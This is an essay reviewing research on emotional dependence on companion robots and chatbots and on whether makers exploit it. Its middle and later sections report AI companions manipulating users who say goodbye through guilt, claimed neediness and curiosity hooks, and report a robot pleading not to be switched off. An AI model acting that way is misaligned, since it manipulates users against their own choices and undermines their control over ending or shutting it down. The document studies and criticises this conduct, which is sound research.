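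It would help to know whether the man has tried to change. If he keeps resolving to see his friends but stays in, and is unhappy about losing them, he meets the definition of emotional dependence. If this continues for a year and seriously damages his marriage or his work, it begins to resemble an addiction. But he may prefer the robot and be able to stop whenever he likes, in which case he has not lost control, though his friends might find his choice sad.

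The third owner is a six-year-old who cannot fall asleep without her robot. Many children need a particular teddy bear at night, and few parents would call that a disorder. Her reliance would be more worrying if she stopped going to her parents when she was frightened, refused to sleep at a friend's house, or slept badly for weeks after the robot broke. The tests for addiction suit her poorly because they concern a person's failure to control their own habit, and her parents largely control hers. Unlike with a teddy bear, there is also a risk that the robot's maker may be able to switch it off.

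### What a review of 12 studies found

Onour Impram and Attila Szabo led a review of 12 studies on robots and chatbots, published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* in 2026. Dolan reports that the team looked at what researchers had measured rather than what they had called it, and separated physical robots from software. They concluded that people can form personally meaningful connections with these machines, but that the studies did not establish attachment in the strict sense or a distinct behavioural addiction.

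In one survey of students who used Replika, 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. Impram and Szabo's team argue that involvement falls on a broad spectrum and that there is no single path from warm feelings to a clinical disorder. A student could feel supported by a chatbot for years without losing control over how much they use it.

The review team searched for work from 2010 to 2025, but the detailed records of the original search did not survive, which is an unusual weakness. The team later checked every included source against published records, removed a doctoral dissertation and a technical survey, and added a study they had missed. This makes each of the 12 studies easier to trust, but nobody can check which other studies the first search found or why the team rejected them. The team describes the set as non-exhaustive, and two of the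 12 were preprints. The review is narrative, so it does not average the studies' results.

A study can fail to establish addiction even when addiction occurs. For example, a study that did not measure whether people had tried to cut back could not have found that they had tried and failed.

Some researchers are more willing to speak of addiction. Treuer and Incze's (2026) viewpoint article, *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, draws on emerging clinical observations to propose treating intensive chatbot use as a potential behavioural addiction that could interact with a vulnerability to psychosis. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* describes users who said that a chatbot dominated their thoughts, that they had tried to quit and failed, and that they became distressed without it. The most common pattern was immersion in role-play, which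 some users preferred to their real lives. These accounts suggest that a few people may meet strict criteria for addiction, but they do not show how many, or whether another condition would better explain the behaviour.

### How little is known about robot owners

The evidence on dependence is much thinner for robots than for chatbots. Of the studies in Dagnino's review that named a system, most examined a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT or a companion chatbot such as Replika. The 30 robot studies that Mitchell and Jeon reviewed were about how bonds form and how strong they are. A high score for fondness cannot show whether an owner can do without the robot.

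Su and colleagues use the phrase "emotional dependence" in connection with robots, but they did not measure it. They interviewed 15 people in China who cared for older adults with cognitive impairment, and only three of these families had a social robot. The researchers used the phrase to name an interview theme, under which they reported that older people who had grown fond of a device were sometimes more willing to use it, and that some carers felt no device could provide human warmth. Neither observation concerns loss of control or harm.

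The best evidence from physical robots is therefore indirect. Most of the older people in Yamazaki's RoBoHoN trial said their loneliness passed within a week, so they could evidently manage without the robot. The case of the nursing-home resident who got worse after losing her robot is closer to dependence, although she may have gone back to how she was before it came.

### Experiments with relationship-seeking chatbots

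Chatbot studies can suggest questions for research on robots, although their results may not apply to robots. The most detailed results come from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered the internal activity of a language model to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". At one extreme it joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have lived experience and gradually disclosed more about itself. At the other it was cold and formal. This method let them vary the model's manner in small steps, much as a drug trial varies the dose.

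In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or government policy, and gave only some versions access to earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

Compared with the colder versions, the warmer ones raised several scores in the main trial. Each score runs from 0 to 100:

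| Measure | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood and connected | 10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | 5.8 |
| Reliance, such as wanting to discuss problems with the AI or acting on its advice | 2.7 |
| Comfort with disclosing personal information | 2.5 |

These effects were modest. They were largest for moderately warm versions, and the most effusive one put some people off. What people talked about mattered more for reliance than the chatbot's manner did, since those who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher than those who discussed policy. Participants clearly noticed when the chatbot had access to earlier conversations, but this made little difference to most outcomes. Being remembered does not seem to be what kept people interested, at least over the four weeks.

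Kirk and colleagues were most concerned about a gap between liking and wanting. In some addictions, people continue to want something they enjoy less and less. At first, participants found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth session the difference was only four points. Meanwhile, they became sadder when conversations ended. Participants could take extra time at the end to say goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single conversation.

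Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which they call a sign of "dependency formation". They estimate that one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a warmer version instead of a colder one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also personal.

The 23% figure does not show how many people became dependent, because everyone had to fall into one of four groups and small fluctuations in the ratings would have put some people in this one. The difference between randomly assigned versions is better evidence, since chance fluctuations should affect all versions equally. Most of the increase in sadness also came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and sadness at an ending is normal. People could fit the pattern without having tried to cut back or neglected anything else. After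 four weeks, the warmer versions had made no detectable difference to emotional health (0.00 standard deviations) or to loneliness and social connection (0.04), so there was no sign that they had helped people or displaced their relationships.

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology measured emotional dependence more directly in a 2025 trial. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes how 981 people used ChatGPT for 28 days. Some typed and others talked to a neutral or more expressive voice, and the researchers assigned them personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to report more emotional dependence and loneliness, and to socialise less with other people.

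Researchers in the trial randomly assigned the chatbot version and the topic, but participants largely decided how long to use the chatbot. The link between heavy use and dependence is therefore a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised trial. To test the effect of time, researchers would have to assign some people to long sessions and others to short ones.

### Companionship and dependence in Guangzhou

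A survey of older people shows why it is worth separating use from dependence. Chen, Yang and Chang (2026), in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, questioned 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China, between March and May 2026. Of these, 168 had used a chatbot in the previous three months for company or reassurance, or to share their feelings. The others had used AI only for practical tasks or not at all.

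The researchers measured loneliness on a three-question scale from 3 to 9. Among people with an average number of family and friends to turn to, those who used AI for company scored 1.18 points lower than those who did not (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.46). The gap was 1.61 points among people with fairly few contacts and 0.67 among people with many. The researchers adjusted these figures for age, income, health, recent bereavement and other circumstances.

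Users who depended more on AI also tended to be lonelier. The 168 users rated four statements from 1 to 5: that they relied on AI to calm down when upset, felt unsettled when the app was unavailable, found it hard to limit their conversations, and struggled to manage their emotions without it. The average rating was 2.69. Each additional point was associated with 0.75 more points of loneliness (0.49 to 1.01), even among people who used AI equally often and had similar social networks. Frequency of use had no clear relationship with loneliness.

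So users can be less lonely on average than non-users, while the most dependent users are lonelier than the others. A service that counted only hours of use would miss this difference. But the study surveyed people at only one point in time, so it cannot show whether dependence makes people lonelier. The users may also have been less lonely than non-users before they tried a chatbot.

The four statements have limits too. Someone in a good marriage might say that they rely on their spouse to calm down and feel unsettled when they are apart. Only the statement about limiting conversations directly concerns control, and none covers harm to other parts of the person's life. Chen and colleagues had not validated the questions and warn against using them for diagnosis. A version for robot owners could add questions about whether they have turned down invitations, lost sleep or tried to put the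 robot away for a few days.

### Who may be at risk

A companion that is always available may appeal strongly to people with an anxious attachment style. PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* describes a questionnaire study in which such people reported more problematic use of chatbots. Dolan adds that the link was stronger among people who tended to see AI as humanlike. In a review, Dagnino and colleagues found that emotional dependence was associated with anxious attachment, loneliness and seeing the AI as warm and reliable. However, almost all the studies they reviewed surveyed people only once, and more than half used students. Anxious people may also report more distress on any questionnaire, whether or not they have trouble controlling a habit.

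Isolation is a more awkward risk factor because isolated people may also have the most to gain. In Guangzhou, users with fewer family and friends to turn to tended to be more dependent (r = −0.30). Yet the difference in loneliness between users and non-users was largest among people with few contacts. Withholding companion robots from isolated people to protect them could therefore deny help to those who need it most. Human support may reduce the risk, though the evidence for this is also only correlational. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* reports that socially anxious people tended to be more dependent on chatbots, but the link was modestly weaker among those who felt well supported by others.

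The usual tests of dependence are hard to apply in dementia. Someone who cannot remember resolving to use the robot less cannot report having broken that resolution, and carers often decide when the robot is available. Carers would have to look for other signs, such as the person refusing food or company to stay with the robot, or remaining distressed after it has gone. Carers' own behaviour also matters. The woman whose mother confides in a robot told Su and colleagues that it relieved her stress and gave her more time for other tasks. That rest may be welcome, but if relatives gradually visit less because the robot seems to be enough, it will have replaced human support even though the person with dementia never chose the robot over them.

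There is even less evidence about young children. Dagnino and colleagues found that younger people were more prone to compulsive use of AI, but their largest study was of adolescents and most of the others were of adults. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* notes that Curio already sells soft toys that use a language model to talk to children as young as three. It is somewhat reassuring that the children in the Luka study outgrew their need for the robot, but a toy that answers everything a child tells it may be harder to outgrow.

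Researchers cannot randomly assign people to be anxious or isolated, but they could give robots to people who are and people who are not, follow both groups for a year and see who has trouble cutting back their use. That would at least show whether the anxiety or isolation came before the dependence.

### What a body might change

A robot's body could deepen reliance in ways a chatbot cannot. An owner can hold a Lovot when upset, and contact with one lowered stress hormones even in people who had never encountered one. If holding the robot reliably calms someone, they may learn to reach for it before they phone a friend. A robot is also hard to ignore. People choose when to open an app, but ElliQ starts conversations and Hyodol greets its owner at the door. Someone trying to cut back would have to switch the robot off or put it in a cupboard, which may feel unkind when it has a face.

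A more lifelike companion may not always produce more dependence. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people who used voice initially seemed less dependent than people who typed, but this advantage shrank with heavy use. Kirk and colleagues found that moderate warmth had the strongest effect. If the same is true of robots, a machine that adds hugs and constant attention to affectionate talk might put some owners off. Nobody appears to have tested this by giving people the same language model in a robot and in an app and comparing how easily they can give it up.

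A robot's body also puts practical limits on its use. The robot usually stays at home, so its owner cannot turn to it on the bus or at work as they could to a phone. It also costs far more than an app. One of the carers in China had wanted a talking robot for her mother-in-law, but her husband thought it too expensive. In Yang and colleagues' survey, very few MOCCA users used the robot almost every day, so widespread dependence on it seems unlikely.

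Poor speech recognition can also limit how much someone relies on a robot. Another carer told Su and colleagues that her father, who has severe cognitive impairment, used to wander every day looking for his dead wife. A robot distracted him, and he stopped leaving the house. But it often misunderstood him, and when nobody was there to help he became anxious and sometimes told it to shut up. His daughter or granddaughter therefore had to stay nearby while he used it, although his daughter had hoped it would spare her from being with him constantly. Better speech recognition might give her that break, but he might then spend much longer alone with the robot.

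## The argument that these bonds exploit users

Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of a person's vulnerability for one's own gain. An owner can become dependent on a robot without anyone profiting from it, so dependence alone is not exploitation. The exploiter, if there is one, would usually be the maker, which sets the price, writes the software and often runs the servers.

Critics tend to argue for parts of the charge separately. Put together, it has four premises:

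1. Robots trigger bonding that people cannot easily switch off.
2. The robot does not return the feeling.
3. The bond gives whoever controls the robot leverage over its owner.
4. That party uses the leverage for gain, on terms the owner would otherwise refuse.

Only the fourth premise describes a wrong. The first three describe only a danger, because a company could have great power over its customers' feelings and never abuse it.

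Much of the argument comes from Scheutz's 2011 book chapter, *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots*. Scheutz pointed out that human emotions evolved among partners who feel something in return, whereas a robot can trigger them and feel nothing. In one example, a hacker takes over a robot and has it recommend products to its owner. Guilt or empathy might stop a friend from doing this, but not a robot. Scheutz also suggested that robots might eventually destroy human societies by exploiting such emotions, a far stronger claim than the example supports.

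### Feelings that are hard to switch off

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, tested how people respond when a robot begs not to be switched off. Eighty-five people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. They planned a week of activities with it and answered its questions about their preferences. With some participants the robot joked and talked about itself, and with others it was businesslike. A voice on a loudspeaker then told them they could switch the robot off if they liked. With about half of the participants, the robot said it was scared and pleaded with them not to.

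Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not. Those who switched it off hesitated an average of 10.0 seconds after a plea and 4.7 seconds without one. Some who left it on said they felt sorry for it or did not want to act against its will. Others were curious about what it would do next or afraid of doing something wrong, so pity does not explain all 13 cases.

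The experiment gives less support to the idea that a bond causes the reluctance. Chatting with the robot beforehand had no significant effect on whether people switched it off. People hesitated longest, 14.4 seconds on average, when a robot that had been businesslike begged them not to. After a friendly conversation, the same plea delayed people by only 6.2 seconds. Horstmann and colleagues think the emotional plea clashed with people's impression of the robot as a machine that kept to its task.

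Thirty of the 43 also switched the robot off despite its plea. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an experimenter urged people to give a robot electric shocks. All of them went up to the maximum voltage, although they showed discomfort and compassion for the robot. People may not be able to help feeling something for a robot, but they can still act against the feeling.

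Spending more time with a robot does not always lead to a strong bond either. In *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2020) followed 14 people aged 61 to 90 in two English retirement villages. The humanoid robot Pepper taught them about the Seven Wonders of the ancient and modern worlds in eight sessions over four weeks. On a questionnaire adapted from research on attachment to objects, five people scored low, seven medium and two high. Scores did not rise significantly over time, and the two high scorers already scored high at the first measurement, after four sessions. However, people are unlikely to see a robot that gives short lectures as a companion, and none of the participants had it at home.

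Knowing that a robot is a machine may not prevent a bond either. HRI Value Compass' *Autonomy*, a guide based on a literature review and focus groups, notes that attachment is hard to minimise even when users are fully informed of a robot's limitations. It cites studies in which people showed affection for the robot seal Paro while fully aware that it was artificial. So the first premise is plausible for some owners, but it overstates how readily people bond with robots and how much their feelings control their behaviour.

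### Cuteness and neediness

Designers can strengthen a robot's appeal by making it look like an infant or ask for attention. Adults in the museum experiment gave more care to the needier Aibo.

Whether an emotional appeal is manipulative depends on its purpose. The legal scholar Woodrow Hartzog imagines a family's robot vacuum cleaner, Rocco, looking up with big, sad eyes and asking for a software upgrade. Paro also has big eyes, but they are meant to calm people. Kate Darling, who ran the mallet experiment, discusses Rocco in her 2021 book *The New Breed*, excerpted in Literary Hub's *on what emotional attachment to robots might mean for the future*. She compares such robots with an early Fitbit activity tracker, which displayed a flower that grew as its wearer walked. The flower appealed to the wearer's wish to nurture something, but most people who buy an activity tracker want to walk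 more. A robot that looks sad until its owner takes her medicine is similar, but if it looks sad until she pays for an upgrade, the company is using the same instinct for its own benefit.

Many cases are less clear. Hyodol's complaint that it has waited all day may please an owner who misses being needed, but it might also lead her to cut short a visit to a friend. She could like the robot's manner and still object to that effect if she noticed it. Nobody appears to have tested whether such complaints keep owners at home.

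### One-sided bonds

Few people think that today's robots love their owners, so the dispute over the second premise is mostly about whether the lack of love matters. Sherry Turkle, the sociologist who watched a grieving woman talk to Paro, thinks it does. In her view, a robot that laughs, cries or expresses concern tricks people into thinking that the relationship is mutual. In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher quotes her conclusion that "simulated love is never love".

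Prescott and Robillard (2020), in *Are friends electric?*, reply that people value many unequal or entirely one-way relationships. A fan can admire a singer who has never heard of them, and people are close to their pets and care for relatives who can no longer do much in return. Some philosophers, following Aristotle, reserve the highest kind of friendship for equals who wish each other well and share values. Robots and dogs would both fail that test, and Prescott and Robillard doubt that it is the right one. They also point to benefits that do not require the robot to have feelings, such as emotional support for children in healthcare and help for autistic people learning social skills.

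These examples show that a bond can be good for someone without being mutual, but they do not show that companion robots are safe. According to Prescott and Robillard, a relationship with a robot carries more ethical risk when it is intense and emotional, or when the balance of power favours the robot. A robot that helps customers in a shop would carry little risk by this measure, but companion robots carry more because their purpose is emotional. The benefits also seem smaller than enthusiasts hope, at least for loneliness.

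Darling's comparison with pets supports both sides, because a bond can be worth having and still give other people a way to exploit it. Americans spent nearly $37 billion on pet food and treats in 2019, and were spending $29 billion a year on veterinary care when Darling wrote. Some owners pay $6,500 for a pet's kidney transplant. Few people would call these owners victims just because a vet earns money from their love for an animal. But Darling also describes a marketing industry that plays on owners' emotions, and thieves in Victorian times who kidnapped dogs for ransom.

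A robot's maker can change what the robot says with a software update, whereas a dog-food company can advertise to a dog's owner but cannot make the dog ask for its brand. Unlike a pet, a robot can also depend on its maker's servers to keep working. The main danger is therefore that a third party controls the robot, more than that the robot and its user lack mutual feeling. Scheutz proposed building robots that could have feelings about themselves and others, but this would restrain a company only if the robot could also refuse the company's instructions.

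### When appearances deceive

Many critics regard deception as the main problem, though none of the four premises mentions it. A false belief that the robot cares could explain why someone accepts terms they would otherwise refuse. Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey, cited by van Maris and colleagues, argue that care robots deceive people because their social behaviour often does not match their abilities. *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies* cites Sparrow and Sparrow's warning that people would exchange real life for life in an "existence simulator". It also reports that professional caregivers disliked the suggestion of giving Pepper the voice of a resident's relative, which they called fake and deceptive.

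Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, has questioned the charge that emotional robots are deceptive in two papers. In *Are emotional robots deceptive?*, he argues that the charge assumes that robots intend to deceive, that their emotions are not real, and that they pretend to be a kind of thing they are not. The first assumption is plainly false of Paro. But van Maris and colleagues note that a robot can deceive without anyone intending it, if its looks or behaviour lead people to expect more than it can do. In *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena* (2017), Coeckelbergh compares such technology to stage magic. The audience enjoys the illusion without believing in magic, much as some owners treat life with a robot as a fiction. This defence works less well for people who do not know they are seeing an illusion.

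Danaher distinguishes three kinds of deception. In external state deception, a robot gives a false impression of the world. In superficial state deception, it appears to have a feeling or ability that it lacks. In hidden state deception, it conceals an ability that it has, as when a robot turns its eyes away but keeps filming with a hidden camera. Danaher regards this kind as a betrayal and the most serious of the three. Turkle worries about superficial state deception, but Danaher argues that it is usually not deception at all. We cannot observe one another's feelings directly, so we judge them by behaviour, and Danaher would apply the same standard to robots.

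Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. They think that emotional expressions help people coordinate with one another, and that we respond to them without first forming a belief about anyone's inner state. They judge a robot's expressions by whether they make the interaction work. Dumouchel and a co-author therefore reject the common charge that emotional robots are "cheating". But a robot's sad face could coordinate well with its owner's behaviour and still lead her to buy something she does not need. Danaher notes that even on this view, a robot could deceive people if its expressions concealed an ulterior motive.

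Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, tested whether ordinary people make the same distinctions. They gave 498 people one of three short stories and asked how far they approved of the robot's behaviour, from −100 to +100:

| Kind of deception | What the robot did | Average approval | Share who called it deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| External state | Told a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband would be home soon | +22.7 | 55% |
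| Superficial state | Told a co-worker it would be sore after carrying a couch | −39.3 | 55% |
| Hidden state | Secretly filmed a guest while cleaning a holiday home | −74.6 | 73% |

Participants agreed with Danaher that hidden state deception was the worst, but most did not think false feelings are harmless. However, the study used only one story for each kind of deception, and the stories differed in other ways. The robot's false complaint of soreness inconvenienced the co-worker, who sent it away and found someone else to help. The secret filming also invaded privacy. About 80% of those who read the filming story said that someone other than the robot had also been deceptive, usually the owner of the property. In the other two stories, most people blamed only the robot.

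People who have met an emotional robot may be more tolerant of emotional deception. After the sessions with Pepper, van Maris and colleagues explained what they meant by emotional deception and asked participants whether the robot had deceived them. Three of the 14 thought it had, but all three found this acceptable because a robot without emotions would have seemed too much like a machine. These three included the two participants with high attachment scores, so recognizing the deception evidently didn't stop them from being fond of the robot.

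But the researchers kept Pepper's displays of emotion mild, limiting them to changes in its voice, head position and gestures. They also excluded two people who scored low on a test of cognitive ability. The study therefore provides little evidence about the people most likely to mistake performed emotion for real emotion.

For *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults* (2023), Berridge, Zhou and colleagues surveyed 825 American adults, with an average age of 64, in June 2020. They asked respondents how they would feel if they had dementia and their main carer let them believe that an artificial companion was a real human. Of the respondents, 69.3% said they would be uncomfortable, including 43.6% who would be very uncomfortable. Among people aged 65 or over, 48.9% would be very uncomfortable, compared with 35.7% of younger people. Most respondents (68.7%) also thought that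 a talking companion would probably or definitely not make them feel less lonely.

The respondents were mostly white, well educated and confident with computers, so they do not represent older Americans. They were also predicting their reactions to a machine that few are likely to have used. The question concerned an extreme deception, whereas Hyodol's owners probably do not think the doll is human. Still, the answers show that people can object in advance to a deception they might later be unable to recognise, so a carer cannot assume that someone who seems content has consented to it.

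### Deception and exploitation can occur separately

To calm a man with dementia, a care worker might let him believe that Paro, a robotic seal, is alive. The worker deceives him, perhaps wrongly, but gains nothing at his expense. His care home would exploit him if it used his belief to cut the staff time he needs and kept the savings.

A company can also exploit users without deceiving them. Suppose it tells customers that their robots are machines without feelings, then triples the subscription fee and explains that it is doing so because it knows they cannot bear to lose the robots. An owner who pays has no false beliefs, but her consent does not make the price fair, any more than a stranded driver's consent makes it fair to charge ten times the normal price for a tow. Darling makes the related point that people who understand exactly what is happening might still be willing to go bankrupt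 over a robot.

The driver's case also answers the objection that companion robots benefit their owners. The tow leaves the driver better off, but the price is still unfair. A robot could likewise make someone less lonely while its maker took advantage of her.

A label saying that a robot has no feelings might correct a false belief, but exploitation could continue because the label would not lower the fee or give the owner an alternative. Deception could also continue without exploitation, for example if a charity gave away a robot programmed to say it loves people.

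### How identity, stories and memory give leverage

The third premise depends on how much an owner would lose by refusing. Suppose a woman would pay up to $60 a month to keep her robot, but only $20 for another of the same kind. Competition can stop makers from charging new customers much more than $20, but no rival can keep her robot running, so its maker could charge her up to $60. Her bond is therefore worth up to $40 a month to the company.

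Identity matters most for repairs. An owner who wants only her own robot may pay more to repair it than a new one would cost. But there is little evidence that owners feel this way, and three people in the RoBoHoN trial bought another unit. The company has less power over repairs when an owner would accept a duplicate, but it could still charge her for the character if nobody else sells that model.

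A story can give a robot a reason to ask for something. If it has said it is lonely, it can add that it would hate to be replaced, or that friends do not leave each other. The experiments on backstories did not involve money, so they cannot show whether owners would pay. Children may be easier to influence because they may take the story as fact. Darling imagines a company adding "Happy Meal" to the vocabulary of robots that help children learn to read.

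Continuity gives the maker leverage when it stores the robot's memories on its own servers, because an owner who switches to a rival has to start again with a robot that has no record of her. *Identification of Ethical Issues and Practice Recommendations*, a review of robots that coach older adults, notes that some older people may fear that their robot will forget them while they are away from home. A company could use that fear to sell a more expensive plan with guaranteed storage of the memories. It is unclear how many owners would pay. Being remembered mattered little in the four-week British chatbot trial, but people have much more to lose after several years with a robot.

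Law and colleagues include subconscious influence among the more severe risks of attachment to robots. Researchers could test for it by offering owners the same optional upgrade either through the robot or by email. If more owners accepted when the robot asked, and the difference was larger among those with stronger bonds, that would be direct evidence that the bond gives the company leverage. A larger effect among new owners would suggest novelty or surprise mattered more, as they may have when the businesslike Nao began to beg.

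### What companies are known to have done

Makers of physical robots have built products that could give them this leverage. In 2021 Sony's robot dog Aibo cost $2,899.99 in the United States. It needed a subscription to Sony's servers, which was free for the first three years, but Sony had not yet said what owners would pay after that. Buyers could therefore grow fond of the dog before they knew how much it would cost to keep it fully working.

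A subscription is not exploitative in itself. Darling acknowledges that servers cost money, and that a subscription charges the people who keep using the robot without raising the initial price for everyone. Whether the fee is fair depends on whether the company bases it on the cost of the service or on how much owners dread losing their robot dogs. Outsiders can't tell from the amount alone, because they rarely know what the servers cost.

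The sums some parents offered to keep Moxie running suggest that its maker had leverage over them, but the company had not used that leverage. Rocco's request for an upgrade, the hacked robot that sells products and the reading robot that mentions Happy Meals are all hypothetical.

The best evidence that companion products use emotional pressure comes from chatbots. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six companion apps responded when users said goodbye. In 200 conversations with each app, they had a language model play the user, exchange four messages with the chatbot and then say it was leaving.

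Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the 1,000 replies were manipulative. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving, while others hinted at something worth staying for or ignored the goodbye. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being and belongs to a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies, which suggests that companion chatbots don't have to manipulate users who try to leave.

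The researchers then tested whether such replies work on real people. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or go on chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of these replies, although the neutral one had different wording. They rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, from 0 to 100:

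| The chatbot's reply to a goodbye | Further messages sent | Extra time spent | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 3.60 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Complains that it did not get an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 seconds | 48 |
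| Says it exists only for the user and needs them | 0.93 | 42 seconds | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer, but enjoyment did not explain why. The hint about one more thing worked by making people curious, while some of the other replies made them angry enough to answer back. In about three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. In 43%, they were polite about it, as if they did not want to hurt the chatbot's feelings.

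This resembles the fourth premise on a small scale, since people stayed longer than they had meant to, and companies generally earn more from this type of product when users stay. But the experiment measured time and messages, not revenue. It also does not show that anyone at the five companies planned the replies. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies came from developers' instructions or from the models' training. On some of the apps, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and Character.ai's characters are made by its users, so a character's creator may have made it clingy.

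The results also suggest that manipulation does not require a bond. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint about one more thing worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. The chatbot's claim that it needed the user, the plea closest to Scheutz's worry, added the least time and was among the most likely to make people want to quit. A company that wanted to keep strangers chatting would do better to make them curious than to have its chatbot say it needs them. However, someone who has lived with a robot for two years might respond quite differently to that plea.

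No comparable study appears to have examined how commercial companion robots respond when their owners try to leave them or switch them off. The CNRS Ethics Committee (2024), which advises France's national research centre, has called for large, long-term studies of how social robots affect users' attachment, autonomy and decisions. Companies could also produce manipulative robots without meaning to. A robot that runs on a language model might learn to plead in the same way as a chatbot, but it could do so while physically present as its owner tries to leave the house.

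## Protecting users who become attached

False beliefs about a robot, unfair fees and sudden closures need different safeguards. Researchers have tested very few safeguards on people who live with a robot, so most of the evidence comes from studies that had another purpose.

### Reminders that the robot is a machine

Lawmakers like reminders because they are cheap and compliance is easy to check. No experiment seems to have compared the bonds of robot owners who were given reminders with those of owners who were not. Indirect evidence suggests reminders would do little to weaken a bond. In the English retirement villages, the two people fondest of Pepper both thought it had deceived them about its emotions. Owners who treat life with a robot as a fiction already know what they would be reminded of.

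Reminders could do more for people who are actually mistaken, such as a four-year-old who thinks her robot is sad when she goes to school. They are less suitable for someone with dementia, who may forget the explanation by the next day and be upset by it again.

Who delivers the reminder also matters. A robot that mentions its own circuits in a warm voice may seem to be confiding in its owner, as the robot tutor did when it complained about its memory. A printed notice or a separate, neutral voice would avoid this.

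Reminding lonely users that a robot is a machine could hurt them. A widow who already knows that her doll is a machine learns nothing from being told every evening, but being told may remind her that nobody else is in the room. This is speculation, though researchers could test it by randomly assigning owners to hear a reminder daily, once at the start, or never. They would need to measure beliefs, reliance and loneliness separately. If reminders changed only owners' beliefs, they would still be honest but would not protect anyone from dependence.

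Checking owners for signs of dependence has a similar problem. Khan and Blagrove, in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads*, warn that repeatedly asking people about a relationship can lead them to form commitments they might not otherwise have put into words. Yang and colleagues suggest that robots show parents how often a child uses them and flag worrying patterns, including the child's affectionate language. This avoids questioning the child but lets parents monitor what the child thought was private.

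### Limits on displays of need or love

Pleading works on some people, as the experiments with Nao and with companion chatbots found. The Flourish app manages without it.

A ban on all affectionate behaviour would take away what some owners value most, such as the feeling that their Hyodol needs them, and it might not reduce reliance much. In the four-week British chatbot trial, the moderately warm versions had larger effects than the most effusive one, so banning only extreme displays would leave those moderate versions untouched.

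A narrower rule would forbid the robot from showing need when its owner is deciding whether to leave, pay or switch it off. The doll could still greet its owner at the door, but if she cancelled her subscription, it could not tell her it was frightened. Before each software update, makers could check that the robot follows the rule by running through those moments many times, as researchers did with the chatbots.

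A robot can respond to being switched off without pleading. *It was Tragic* (2025) tested how people responded to an industrial robot's movement as it was turned off. People read social meaning into the movement even though the robot had no human features, and the movement's design determined whether they found the experience unpleasant, neutral or pleasant. A companion robot could therefore settle down as if to sleep, which might spare its owner some guilt without discouraging her from switching it off.

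### Prompts towards human contact

Some robots encourage their owners to contact other people. ElliQ, for example, suggests calling family. Such prompts address the risk that a robot will replace human company, but the evidence that they work is weak. In the Tokyo trial, relatives could send messages through the robot, yet participants did not have significantly more contact with other people. Prompts also do little for people with nobody to call.

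Regular breaks from the robot may do more than prompts. *Engagement Is Not Transfer* (2026) describes an eight-week trial with autistic children who already had a robot called Qrobot at home. The researchers randomly assigned families either to carry on as usual or to keep the robot out of the child's sight and reach. In the 18 families who put it away and whose results could be analysed, every guardian said the child had not used it.

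*Beyond Usability* (2026), which appears to report the same trial, found that the children who kept using the robot became less anxious but did not consistently carry social skills over to other people. Several children without the robot initiated social contact more often and got better at recognising emotions. The paper concludes that success with vulnerable users may mean the robot becomes unnecessary.

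The sample was modest, and the results came mainly from questionnaires and interviews. Guardians knew which group they were in, and some may have spent more time with a child who had just lost a robot. A break might also take away a benefit, since continued use reduced anxiety in the trial. Makers also have a financial reason not to help users stop needing their robots, since they would lose subscription income.

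### Memories, offline software and reserves

An owner who can take her robot's memories elsewhere has less to lose by leaving its maker. An export would need to include the robot's character as well as its memories. A plain list of past conversations would be easier to produce, but another robot might not be able to use it. EU data protection law already gives people a right to move their data, though Yang and colleagues consider the technical means of doing so underdeveloped.

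Even a perfect export may not preserve the relationship. Replika users kept their accounts and still felt that their companions had changed. Exports also create a privacy risk, since a robot's memory may include what visitors said in front of it. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) treats deleting or archiving these memories, and supporting users who have become attached, as part of retiring a robot. Owners may reasonably want either deletion or archiving, so a maker should ask them which they prefer before it closes.

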